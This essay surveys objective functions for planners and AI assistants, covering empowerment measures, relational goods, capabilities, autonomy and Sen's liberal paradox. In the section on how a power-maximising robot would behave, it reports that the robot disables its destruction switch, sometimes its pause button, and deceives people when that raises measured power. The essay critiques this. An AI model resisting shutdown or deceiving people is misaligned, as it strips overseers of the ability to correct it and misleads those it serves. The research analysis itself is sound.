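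An assistant that serves one person can also take options away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost out:

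| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another, it left the bystander stuck in a corner behind a box because the user never needed to go there. The figures count any loss, however small, so they measure how often bystanders lose influence but not how much.

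Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among the 106 layouts where the one-user version had harmed the bystander, the combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that the method does not determine whom to prioritise, so designers who ignore preferences still have to decide how to weigh people against each other.

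Empowerment also counts influence that is useless to everyone. Suppose Ana can have a panel with four buttons, one for each flat on offer, or a panel with ten light switches. The buttons give her 2 bits of empowerment and the switches give her 10, so an empowerment maximiser would give her the switches. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large. Even in simulated environments built to exclude this problem, measures of influence and of goal attainment agreed on the best state only about half the time.

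### Counting the goals a person can attain

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces influence with the ability to attain goals, and includes everyone the system affects. Sen's capability approach inspired the measure. The system models how the world works and how people would act given each goal they might have, but it does not infer which goals they actually have.

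A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Ana's flat is dry. Ana's score for a goal is the chance that she would attain it if she tried, discounted for delay. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a goal she is sure to reach in two steps scores 0.81. Heitzig and Potham start from six axioms, including that only the probabilities of different courses of events matter and that a goal scores zero if and only if she cannot reach it. These axioms imply that the score in each state depends on an average over the states that could come next, but do not determine the exact form. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest form, which they describe as a pragmatic choice.

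The next step combines Ana's scores into her individual power, in bits:

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all her possible goals)

Here ζ is a number above 1 that sets how much reliability matters. Suppose Ana can choose between two flats and is certain to get the one she picks. With ζ = 2, she has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. If she could instead apply for any one of four flats, with a 50% chance of getting it, she would have log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, the same as if the council had assigned her a flat without asking.

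The axioms force this formula piece by piece:

- Neutrality says that it matters only how many goals have each score, not which goals they are. Together with continuity, independence between goals and the rule that unreachable goals add nothing, it makes power depend on a sum with one term per goal.
- Preference for reliability says that power rises when a less attainable goal loses some chance of success and a more attainable one gains the same amount. This makes each term curve upwards.
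- Delay invariance says that slowing down every goal equally never changes a ranking. Only terms of the form C^ζ, with ζ above 1, then remain.
- Additivity says that a person's power over two unconnected parts of life is the sum of the two. This requires the logarithm.

The axioms do not determine the value of ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. With that value, someone who can secure any of four outcomes has 2 bits, and someone who gets one of the four at random, whatever they do, has −2.

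### Combining people, times and risks

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

where ξ is a positive number that sets aversion to inequality. Suppose Move would leave Ana with 3 bits and Cai with 1, while Repair would leave them with 2 each. With ξ = 1, Move scores −log₂(1/8 + 1/2), or about 0.68, and Repair scores −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. Repair wins although the bits add up to 4 either way.

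This form follows from treating people alike, delay invariance, an axiom that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, and one of two further axioms. The first is that shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. The second is that a person can suffer a loss so large that no gain to one equally powerful person outweighs it.

With ξ = 1, if someone falls from 1 bit to 0, losing their last choice between two things, no gain to one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham compare this protection to minimal individual rights, but it is weaker than a right because the total would still go up if two other people each rose from 1 bit to more than 2. A larger ξ increases the number of people who would have to gain to outweigh the loss, but at any value of ξ, gains to enough people can outweigh it.

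The formula also penalises additional people. A group of two people with 2 bits each scores 1, while a group of three people with 2 bits each scores about 0.42. A robot that could influence births would therefore have a reason to prevent them. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics when the objective covers very large populations, but do not try to solve them.

Similar formulas then combine power at different times, with later times discounted, and power across uncertain futures. Here the axioms allow the robot's objective to penalise unevenness, reward it or ignore it. Heitzig and Potham choose to penalise it, because they want people's power to be steady and predictable. With a risk parameter of 1, an even chance of a future worth 3 bits or one worth 1 bit scores about 1.68, while a guaranteed 2 bits scores 2.

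Finally, the robot maximises "softly". It takes each action with a probability proportional to 2^(mQ), where Q is the action's score in bits and m sets how strictly the robot maximises. If m is 1, the robot is twice as likely to take an action as one that scores one bit lower, and if m is 5 it is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which a strict maximiser might drive to extremes. But a soft maximiser will sometimes take a bad action. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), points out that a soft maximiser with access to a switch that destroys the world has some chance of pressing it.

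### How the robot would behave

Heitzig and Potham derive the robot's behaviour in a series of small models. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer someone who makes mistakes. With k options, the person picks the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β is their reliability, as in the Boltzmann model of choice. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, three menus compare like this:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits |
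|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 |

The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is roughly 6 here. A robot that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options.

This is Heitzig and Potham's answer to the objection that more options can be a burden. It addresses the burden of making mistakes, but not the worry of choosing or the pressure that an option can bring. For instance, once Cai is free to leave the estate, a landlord can press Cai to go. The answer also makes people's freedom depend on the robot's opinion of their judgement. The best menu has about 19 options for someone with β = 3 and only 2 for someone with β = 1, so a robot that underrates Ana's judgement will offer her fewer options.

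The robot also asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, the person's score for getting what they want is 0.89 when the robot obeys at once and 0.96 when it asks once. Asking twice lowers the score slightly because of the delay. The robot also commits in advance to how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

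Less reassuringly, in most cases the robot disables a button that would destroy it, since destruction would end its help for good, but leaves its pause button working. In one numerical example, a person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. If the robot in this example expects the person to press pause more than about one time in eleven, it disables the pause button too.

The robot may also deceive people. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both predict the other correctly, one is certain to attain their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the robot makes each wrongly expect the other not to cooperate, both cooperate and each has a three-in-four chance. The inequality-averse objective favours the deception. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs.

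They also say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot manipulates people or refuses to be switched off only when this increases human power by its own measure. That reply is weak for the off switch, which people need most when the robot's measurements are wrong.

In the only simulation in the 2025 paper by Heitzig and Potham, a locked door separated a person from part of a small grid, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. So the objective can produce useful help in a simple setting. The simulation included only one person, so it could not test how the robot would share power between people or whether it would deceive them.

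### How value judgements return

When every goal is certain, neutrality makes the robot count goals, much as Pattanaik and Xu's rule counts options. Suppose Move lets Cai choose among eight wall colours, while Repair lets Cai choose between eating alone and eating with Ana and Ben. If these are the only goals, Move gives Cai 3 bits and Repair gives 1. But if the list of goals splits the shared meals into ten dishes, Repair offers eleven goals, or about 3.5 bits, and ranks higher, even though both lists describe the same life for Cai.

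Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that whoever lists the goals could distort the result. They therefore treat every possible state of the robot's world model as a goal, so that nobody writes a separate list. What counts then depends on the model's level of detail. If it records wall colours but not who eats with whom, Cai's evening meals with others are not counted. Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen level of detail or set of goals could lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. In a later paper, Heitzig, Ruiz-Serra and Gavenčiak do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself.

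The choice of goals also affects comparisons between people. Heitzig and Potham note that scores for attaining a goal run from 0 to 1 for everyone, so nobody can dominate the total by having enormous utilities. But a person's power also depends on how many goals are counted. If the robot's list divides Ana's possible goals more finely than Ben's, Ana will look more powerful and the robot will direct its help to Ben.

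Another remedy is to give more weight to goals that people are more likely to have. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could start with equal weights and adjust them as it learns, which would move it gradually from pure empowerment towards ordinary assistance. Cai's meals could then outweigh the wall colours, but the robot would have to infer what people want, which the approach was designed to avoid. London and Heidari's model of assistance instead uses a list of fundamental capabilities, which Heitzig and Potham consider difficult to compile. Equal weights avoid both tasks, but they treat a choice of wall colour as being as important as the chance to eat with friends.

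## How friendship, family and community enter the objective

Friendship is a relational good, one that exists only between particular people and depends on their attitudes to each other. Cai cannot have dinner with Ana and Ben unless they come, and the dinner would mean less to Cai if they came only because the council had told them to. A dry flat, by contrast, would help Ana's asthma whoever lived next door and whatever they thought of her. Most objective functions start from a separate score for each person, so a planner has to decide how relational goods should affect those scores.

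### Other people in a person's utility

*A Theory of Social Interactions* (Becker, 1974) adds other people to the standard economic model of a consumer in two ways. In the first, other people's characteristics, such as their opinion of someone, help to produce the things that person wants, much as food and fuel do. Let R be the amount of company Cai has in a week. Cai gets some of it, D, without trying, and can add more, h, by spending money, so R = D + h. Becker adds the value of D to a person's money income and calls the total "social income". Suppose Cai has an income of £200 a week, gets four evenings of company by living next door to Ana and Ben, and could arrange another evening for £10 in fares and food. Cai's social income is £200 + 4 × £10 = £240. If Cai moved and lost the four evenings, it would fall to £200.

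The planner could then compare Cai's loss of £40 a week with the fares that Ben would save. But £40 is the right figure only if the evenings Cai can buy are as good as the free ones, which Becker assumes to keep the model simple. If £10 buys an evening at a social club, valuing the loss at £40 a week assumes that the strangers there can replace Ana and Ben.

Becker's second way is to put one person's welfare inside another's utility function. Suppose a parent earns £60 a day and a selfish child earns £40, and the parent gives the child £10 so that each has £50. The child could give up £10 of income to raise the parent's by £30. The family's income would rise from £100 to £120 and the parent would again share it equally, so the child does it and ends up with £60 instead of £50. Becker calls this the "rotten kid" theorem. If one member of a family cares enough about the others to give them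 money, even a selfish member has reason to maximise the family's total income. The result can fail if the parent cares about particular things the child consumes, such as education, and pays only for those.

The selfish child behaves just like a loving one, but the parent may care very much about the difference. Becker's first model could account for this by making the child's affection one of the characteristics the parent wants, so utility theory can include relational goods. Measuring that affection is harder, because the family's spending doesn't show it.

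### What happened when families could move

A housing lottery in the Indian city of Ahmedabad gives unusually good evidence on what people lose by moving away from their neighbours. In 1987 the Self Employed Women's Association, a trade union, held a draw for subsidised houses among 497 members who rolled cheap cigarettes at home, and 110 won. The city built the houses six years later, 7.5 miles from the centre, and the rent was less than half of what the losers paid on average. Because the winners were chosen by chance, Barnhardt, Field and Pande could compare them with the losers fourteen years after the houses were ready, in *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation* (2016). They surveyed 443 of the women, or relatives of those who had died or could not answer.

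All the winners signed a lease, but 34% never moved in, and another 32% moved in and later left. On average, winners had somewhat better housing than losers, but their incomes, their health and their children's outcomes were no better. Winners lived further from their adult children and saw them less. They were also 6 to 9 percentage points less likely to know someone they could borrow from, depending on what they needed. Losers, unlike winners, reported getting help from people they knew when something went badly wrong. These averages include the winners who never moved in, so the effects on those who did were probably larger.

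Of the winners who had left the colony and gave a reason, 76% named some form of isolation. Barnhardt and colleagues conclude that people gave up the houses mainly to keep their social ties. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The answer was missing in 29 cases, and "isolation" can also mean being far from shops and clinics. Many of those who left sold or sublet their houses illegally, so they did not give up the whole subsidy. Still, a planner who scored the scheme on rent and building quality would have called it a success, although two-thirds of the winners were living somewhere else. The winners who left had somewhere to go back to, which Cai might not.

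Survey research also suggests that company matters to welfare. Using the World Values Survey of many countries, Luigino Bruni and Luca Stanca found in 2008 that people who spent more time with family and friends, or in voluntary groups, were more satisfied with their lives. Cheerful people may find company more easily, though, and a survey can't separate the two effects as well as a lottery can. Bruni and Stanca also argue that television crowds out time with others. If so, people may have less company than they would all like, because someone who stays in to watch television doesn't bear the loss to friends who would have liked a visitor.

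### Counting a benefit twice

If one person's welfare is part of another's utility, a planner who adds up utilities can count the same benefit more than once. Suppose Alice and Bob, who live together, would each gain 3 from better heating. They also care about each other, so each one's utility rises by half of any rise in the other's. Each one's total rise, U, is then 3 + 0.5U, which gives U = 6. The heating provides two benefits of 3, but the planner records a total of 12. If two strangers would gain 5 each from the same heating, the planner records only 10 for them. The planner therefore heats Alice and Bob's flat, although the strangers would benefit more from the heating itself.

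An objective meant to take relationships seriously by counting people's concern for one another would favour those who already have relationships. If Dee has just arrived and knows nobody, a benefit to Dee adds less to the total than an equal benefit to Ana, whose neighbours are fond of her. Counting concern would do no harm if everyone cared about everyone else to the same degree, because that would multiply every total by the same amount.

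Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, shows that a couple can go wrong in this way even when nobody else is involved. Alice and Bob could rent a larger apartment with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and another $50 for the other to have theirs, so the benefits seem to total $300, against extra rent of $250. But if they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Each is $25 worse off and also minds the other's loss. The $300 included the value each places on the other's room but left out their concern about the other's rent.

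Bergstrom recommends adding up only what each person would pay for their own benefit. The published version of the paper, Bergstrom (2006), explains that this is right when people's concern for others respects what those others want, but may not be if Bob cares about Alice's safety and not about what she has to pay for it. Including what people would pay for others' benefit can make a large difference. In a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, that Bergstrom cites, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

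The economist Michael Hanemann objected to leaving these amounts out, arguing that a wish to help others is as legitimate a reason for valuing something as any other. Bergstrom also concedes that the private test can be too strict. Suppose Alice is well off and Bob is not, and she would willingly pay the full $100 cost of a room that is worth $90 to Bob and nothing to her. Both would rather have the room than not, but it fails the test because its $90 private value is less than its cost. Rejecting the room is still defensible, because both would be better off if Alice gave Bob $95 in cash instead.

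Whether the planner should remove the extra 6 from Alice and Bob's heating depends on what utility represents. If it represents experience, and each is happier because the other is warm, then the planner has measured 12 units of happiness and counted nothing twice. Dee's disadvantage is then a reason to doubt that the council should maximise total happiness, but it doesn't show that the total is wrong. If utility represents preference, the figure may include commitment in Sen's sense, like Ben's vote for Repair. The case for removing the commitment is much stronger, because Alice gets nothing from it and Bob's benefit is already in his score.

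Friendship makes it hard to separate a person's own benefit from their concern for others. Ben benefits from the evening meals partly because he is eating with a friend, and they would not be dinners with a friend if he cared nothing for Cai.

### Whether a maximiser can be a friend

In 1976 the philosopher Michael Stocker described a patient who is bored and restless after a long illness and delighted when Smith comes to visit. When the patient thanks Smith, Smith replies that it was simply the right thing to do, and perhaps that nobody else needed cheering up more or was easier to cheer up. The patient takes this for modesty at first, then realises that Smith means it. Smith has done what a maximiser of welfare should do, but the visit is worth less to the patient because Smith did not come out of friendship. Stocker argues that someone who acts only to produce the most good can't have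 some of the goods that matter most, since love and friendship require caring about a particular person.

Joseph Raz thought that friendship also requires refusing to put a price on it. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to spend a month away from their spouse, though they might accept a job that took them away for just as long. For Raz, part of being a good spouse or friend is not treating the relationship as something one could exchange for money. This source of incommensurability differs from the one in the hard choice between freedom and security, where a person compares two lives and finds neither better. Being willing to compare a relationship with money already shows that something is missing from it.

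Ruth Chang replied that refusing to sell a friendship does not show that it can't be compared with money. Most people would say that a friendship is worth more than a dollar, which is a comparison, and a good friend may refuse larger offers for the same reason. Someone may also compare two things and still think it wrong to trade them. Chang's reply seems right about the dollar, but it doesn't give the planner a rate of exchange, because someone can think friendship far more valuable than money without having in mind a sum that would equal it.

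In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, as well as to different degrees. We use tools, admire paintings, respect strangers and love friends, and each of these attitudes has its own standards for how to behave. Friends return favours over time without keeping strict accounts, so a guest who put £10 on the table after dinner would insult the host, even if the meal cost exactly £10. On Anderson's view, scoring how much someone values a flat and a friend on a single scale leaves out the difference between using the flat and loving the friend.

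Peter Railton defended maximising against this sort of criticism in 1984 by separating the standard that makes an act right from the motives a person should have. In his example, Juan and Linda are married but live apart for work. Linda sounds depressed, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her, although a charity could have done more good with the fare. He goes because he loves her, without working out the consequences. The trip may be wrong by a maximising standard. But someone with Juan's character may do more good over a lifetime than someone who calculates every visit, so the standard itself can recommend having that character. The standard still constrains Juan, because he would live differently if he came to think his way of life morally indefensible.

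This answers Stocker well, since Juan visits his wife, Linda, out of love. Some critics still find it troubling that his love depends on a condition, even one that may never apply.

### A planner who acts on other people's friendships

A housing officer doesn't need Railton's defence as Juan does, because Juan has to reconcile maximising welfare with loving his wife. Stocker's patient is hurt to learn that Smith visited out of duty because Smith had seemed to be a friend, and nobody expects the council to be a friend. Ana and Ben can eat with Cai because they like Cai, while the officer adds up everyone's benefits. Raz's argument that putting a price on a friendship betrays it doesn't apply to the officer either, because the officer is an outsider and betrays nobody by assigning a value to the dinners.

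The officer still needs a figure, which Railton's reply does not provide. The obvious way to get it is to ask Cai how much money would make up for the dinners, but if Raz is right, a good friend may refuse to answer. Analysts who run such surveys often discard these refusals as "protest" responses, so the people who care most about their neighbours may be left out of the data. Juan's moral standard affects Linda only through Juan, who loves her, whereas the officer can end the dinners whatever the friends think, and will do so if the totals are 19 for Move and 17 for Repair.

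A policy can also change the relationships it is meant to take into account. The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to wait with their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for 20 weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres, chosen at random, began to charge 10 shekels (then about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre each week:

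| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it was removed. One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. If so, charging for something can damage the relationship around it, and dropping the charge may not repair the damage. But Gneezy and Rustichini develop another explanation that has little to do with relationships. The contract did not say what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. On this account, parents took the fine as a sign that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they had to expect, and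 they still believed this after it ended.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In remarks quoted in a 2005 Econlib post, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment over 18 weeks in ten centres whose managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls, this time recording each family separately. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine and did not fall afterwards. It rose most among families who had often been late before. The note promised a fuller analysis, which seems never to have been published, according to a reader's comment under the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024).

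In online surveys in 2020, other researchers described a similar day-care centre, and respondents said that a fine would make them late less often, the opposite of the original result. They went back to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but none of these studies independently confirms the original result. The day-care experiments give a planner reason to test a charge or payment before relying on it, but they are weak support for the general claim that putting a price on a relationship destroys it.

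### Capabilities that need other people

A planner could treat the company of others as something people should be able to have, instead of putting a price on it. Affiliation is on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, and Robeyns notes that Nussbaum gives it an "architectonic" role, meaning that it shapes all the others. Being well housed, for example, includes being able to have people round.

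Some critics nevertheless find the capability approach too individualistic. Séverine Deneulin and Frances Stewart objected in 2002 that it treats people as if they made choices independently of their society. Robeyns replies that this objection conflates two claims. Ethical individualism is the view that only individuals ultimately matter in evaluating a state of affairs. Explanatory individualism is the view that facts about individuals can in principle explain everything that happens in a society. The capability approach includes the first but does not need the second. A planner can believe that the estate matters only for what it does for its residents, and still recognise that facts about each tenant separately would never explain why three of them have dinner together.

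Other writers want to add capabilities that belong to groups. Peter Evans argued that poor people often depend on unions, village councils and similar organisations to gain the freedoms they value, and Solava Ibrahim has studied self-help groups from the same perspective. Robeyns accepts the term "collective capability" but limits it to capabilities that people can gain only by acting together. Women who were denied the vote had to act together to win it, whereas someone can learn a language with just a teacher or a book. Once the women won, each had the vote herself, so Robeyns counts collective capabilities as a special kind of personal capability.

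Stewart uses "group capability" differently, to mean the average of the members' individual capabilities, which she thinks helps to explain violent conflict between groups. Under Move, this average could rise for a tenants' association because each tenant has better housing and more money, even though the tenants lose their ability to bargain with the council as a body. That loss may not be permanent. In Ahmedabad, lottery winners participated less in their city-wide union than losers did, but reported more collective action in their own neighbourhoods.

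Friendship raises a harder problem, because it needs another person's free consent. On the standard definition, a capability is an option that a person gets if they choose it. Ana and Cai can each choose to eat alone, but they have dinner together only if both want to. Strictly speaking, the shared dinner is therefore in neither person's capability set. If the planner adds up what each can secure independently, it counts no loss to either of them from Move, even though Move ends the dinners.

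Robeyns discusses further capabilities that depend on other people's choices. Either parent of a small child may be able to take a demanding job, but not both at once. A child's protection from measles depends on enough other families choosing vaccination. She suggests looking at what people actually achieve as well as at their capability sets, which would at least take Cai's dinners into account. But a government could make vaccination compulsory and protect children just as well, whereas making Ana eat with Cai would give Cai company without making them friends.

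The planner could instead record the chance that Cai would succeed in having dinner with Ana, in line with Robeyns's suggestion that capabilities can be more or less robust. But a planner maximising that chance could have a reason to isolate Ana, because Cai would be more likely to succeed if she had no other friends within reach. It makes more sense to say that Cai has a capability to make and keep friends among people who are willing, and that it depends on things like distance, free time and a table big enough for three. The council can help with these while leaving Ana free to stay at home, though it can't guarantee that anyone will come.

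### Equality between people

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Anderson criticises the view that justice means compensating people for bad luck. She imagines a government board that sends money to people whom nobody wants as a friend. In an accompanying letter, the board explains that they are too unattractive and awkward to find company, and that it can't make anyone befriend them because others have freedom of association, but that it hopes the money will be some comfort. The payment might make up for the loss on some scale of welfare, but by sending it the state would also show the recipients that it looks down on them.

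Anderson sees equality as a relation between people, who are equals when nobody dominates, exploits or humiliates anyone else and each has to justify their claims to the others. An equal distribution of welfare is therefore not enough. If the council paid Cai £40 a week to make up for the lost dinners, Cai's score might recover, but Anderson would also want to know whether the council had listened to Cai as it listened to Ana and Ben.

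Anderson still uses capabilities to say what a society owes its members. People should be able to escape oppressive relationships and take part in society as equal citizens, which includes having enough to eat and being able to work on fair terms and appear in public without shame. Society does not owe them capabilities such as being good at cards. A planner could add the capabilities it does owe to each person's score, but would then have to decide how much extra comfort makes up for being treated as an inferior. Anderson would reject this trade-off and guarantee these capabilities to everyone.

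Anderson's guarantee protects Cai against contempt and exclusion more than against loneliness. If Cai could still work, vote and meet anyone in the city on equal terms after the move, the guarantee would be fully met, but Cai might still eat alone every night.

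## How autonomy enters the objective

Suppose the council finds better flats on a single street, so that Cai could keep the evening meals after moving. By the planner's measure, every resident would now gain from the move, but all three refuse to go:

| | Ana | Ben | Cai | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Move | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 |

The planner could treat control over one's own home as a component of welfare and subtract points for moving people against their will. With a deduction of 1 point per resident, Move scores 20 and still wins. With a deduction of 3 points per resident, it scores 14 and loses. In both cases, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the loss of autonomy. The planner could even force Ana out of her flat to give two other tenants more control over their lives, because total autonomy would rise.

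The planner can also count only preferences that are autonomous. If the residents are well informed and under no pressure, a planner who equates welfare with satisfied preferences must conclude that the table is wrong, since it scores Move above the option they prefer. If they are refusing only because a neighbour has threatened anyone who leaves, the planner can disregard the refusals and keep the table.

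If autonomy is a constraint, the planner cannot choose Move until the residents agree, whatever the scores. This protects people from a planner who is wrong about what is good for them. But if the council can rebuild an estate only when all 300 tenants consent, one refusal leaves the other 299 in damp flats. A constraint based on consent also needs a test for which agreements count, because a tenant who signs under threat has not really agreed.

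### Well-being, agency and process

Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from their agency, which is their pursuit of the goals they have reason to value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone gives up a promising career to fight for global justice, work that brings an unsteady income and travel to dangerous places. The choice lowers their well-being, but they value the freedom to make it.

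Giving someone more freedom as an agent can reduce their well-being. If the council gives Ben a veto over the original plan to scatter the residents across the city, he gains freedom as an agent. But he may use the veto for Cai's sake, as with the vote for Repair, and end up worse off. A planner who maximises well-being therefore has a reason to withhold the veto. Scoring people on whether they achieve their goals would remove that reason, but would count Cai's meals twice.

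Sen also distinguishes the opportunity aspect of freedom, which is what a person is able to achieve, from the process aspect, which is how things come about, including who makes the decision. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines Kim, who wants to spend Sunday at home. If thugs drag Kim outside and dump him in a gutter, he loses both aspects of freedom. If they instead order him to stay indoors and threaten to punish him if he leaves, he ends up where he wanted to be, but someone else has made the decision. Whether he has also lost an opportunity depends on whether he wanted only to be at home or wanted to choose freely to be there.

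An objective that counts people's options can leave out the process by which outcomes are reached, so Heitzig and Potham's robot could deceive people to give them more power. The planner can score "Move after a ballot" and "Move by order" separately, but process then becomes one more component of the total, which can be traded off against the others.

### The liberal paradox

Protecting even a small area of personal choice can conflict with the Pareto principle. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the idea that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer them white. He then weakens this as far as he can, requiring only that at least two people each decide how society ranks at least one pair of options.

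Sen's best-known example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy it even more if Prude had to read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
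| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude should decide. Prude prefers nobody, so society ranks "nobody" above "Prude".
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide. Lewd wants to read it, so society ranks "Lewd" above "nobody".
3. Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. By the Pareto principle, society ranks "Prude" above "Lewd".

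Each option now ranks below another, so society has no best choice.

The proof extends beyond the book example. Suppose there are four different options, and Ana has the final say between x and y, and Ben between z and w. Ana's order, from best to worst, is w, x, y, z, and Ben's is y, z, w, x. Ana's preference puts x above y in the social ranking, and Ben's puts z above w. Both prefer w to x and y to z, so the Pareto principle requires the social ranking to do the same. The result is a cycle in which w ranks above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w. If the two pairs share an option, the cycle is shorter, as with the book. So no rule that works for all preferences and always yields a best option can satisfy both the Pareto principle and this minimal liberty. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't require independence of irrelevant alternatives or a transitive social ranking.

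Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham objected that Sen had misdefined liberalism. Sen's reply, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, points out that they did not question the theorem itself. The more useful responses each weaken or drop at least one of the theorem's conditions.

One response is to let people trade their rights. In the version that Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes, Lewd and Prude agree that Prude will read the book, which both prefer to Lewd reading it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard developed a theory of such waivable rights in 1974. Sen doubted that the bargain would hold, because Prude has good reason to pretend to read the book, and checking would intrude on what the right protects.

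Robert Nozick proposed instead that rights should limit the options before anyone ranks them. Prude and Lewd then each decide for themselves whether to read the book, so Prude doesn't and Lewd does. This outcome respects their rights but violates the Pareto principle, because both would have preferred Prude to read it rather than Lewd.

A third response is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. If only Prude's wish not to read and Lewd's wish to read count, Lewd reads the book and the paradox disappears. But a planner who ignores every preference about other people also ignores Ben's concern for Cai, and must make a further judgement to separate concern from meddling. Christian List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that the paradox also affects the republican idea of freedom, which is associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, people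 are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. List thinks that restricting preferences to avoid the paradox is harder to defend under this view.

Nozick's approach looks the most practical for the council. Tenants can decide about their own walls and reading, and the planner can maximise welfare among the options that remain, as long as the council doesn't also promise to follow every unanimous preference.

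### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved a broader result in 2001, which they restate and defend in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2004). Suppose a planner's score for outcomes depends on anything besides individual utilities, which here represent preferences. Suppose also that the score is continuous in some good that everyone wants, so that a tiny amount more of it can't make the score jump. Then the planner will sometimes rank one outcome above another that everyone prefers.

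To see why, return to the new flats on a single street, and suppose the residents are now willing to move. The council can move them after a ballot or by order, and their utilities are 8, 8 and 7 either way. The planner values consultation and adds 1 point for the ballot, so the ballot scores 24 and the order 23. Now suppose the order comes with a small gift that raises each resident's utility by 0.1. The order then scores 23.3, so the planner still picks the ballot, but all three residents would prefer the order with the gift. Any bonus for the ballot produces this result if the gift is small enough.

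Kaplow and Shavell apply the theorem to the idea that punishment should fit the crime, and to the view that social decisions should be based on capabilities. In the capabilities case, if a planner values access to an evening class that none of the residents wants, there is some sum of money that every resident would prefer to the class but that the planner would refuse to give them instead.

In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, Howard Chang (2000) disputes how much this rules out, describing rules that favour the fairest option unless everyone prefers another. With such a rule, the council would choose the order with the gift, but would return to the ballot if even one resident objected. The rule never violates the Pareto principle and still uses information about fairness. It avoids the theorem because it isn't continuous, as adding any gift, however small, switches the council's choice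 from the ballot to the order.

Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a trivial saving could outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone agrees to waive their claim to fairness. His rules also break independence, because the ranking of two options can depend on a third. In the Prude and Lewd example, if Lewd can't read the book, "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads" because Prude has a right not to read it. If Lewd can read it, both may prefer that Prude read it instead, and Prude may waive the right. Such violations seem reasonable if people can bargain with their rights, though Kaplow and Shavell call them absurd.

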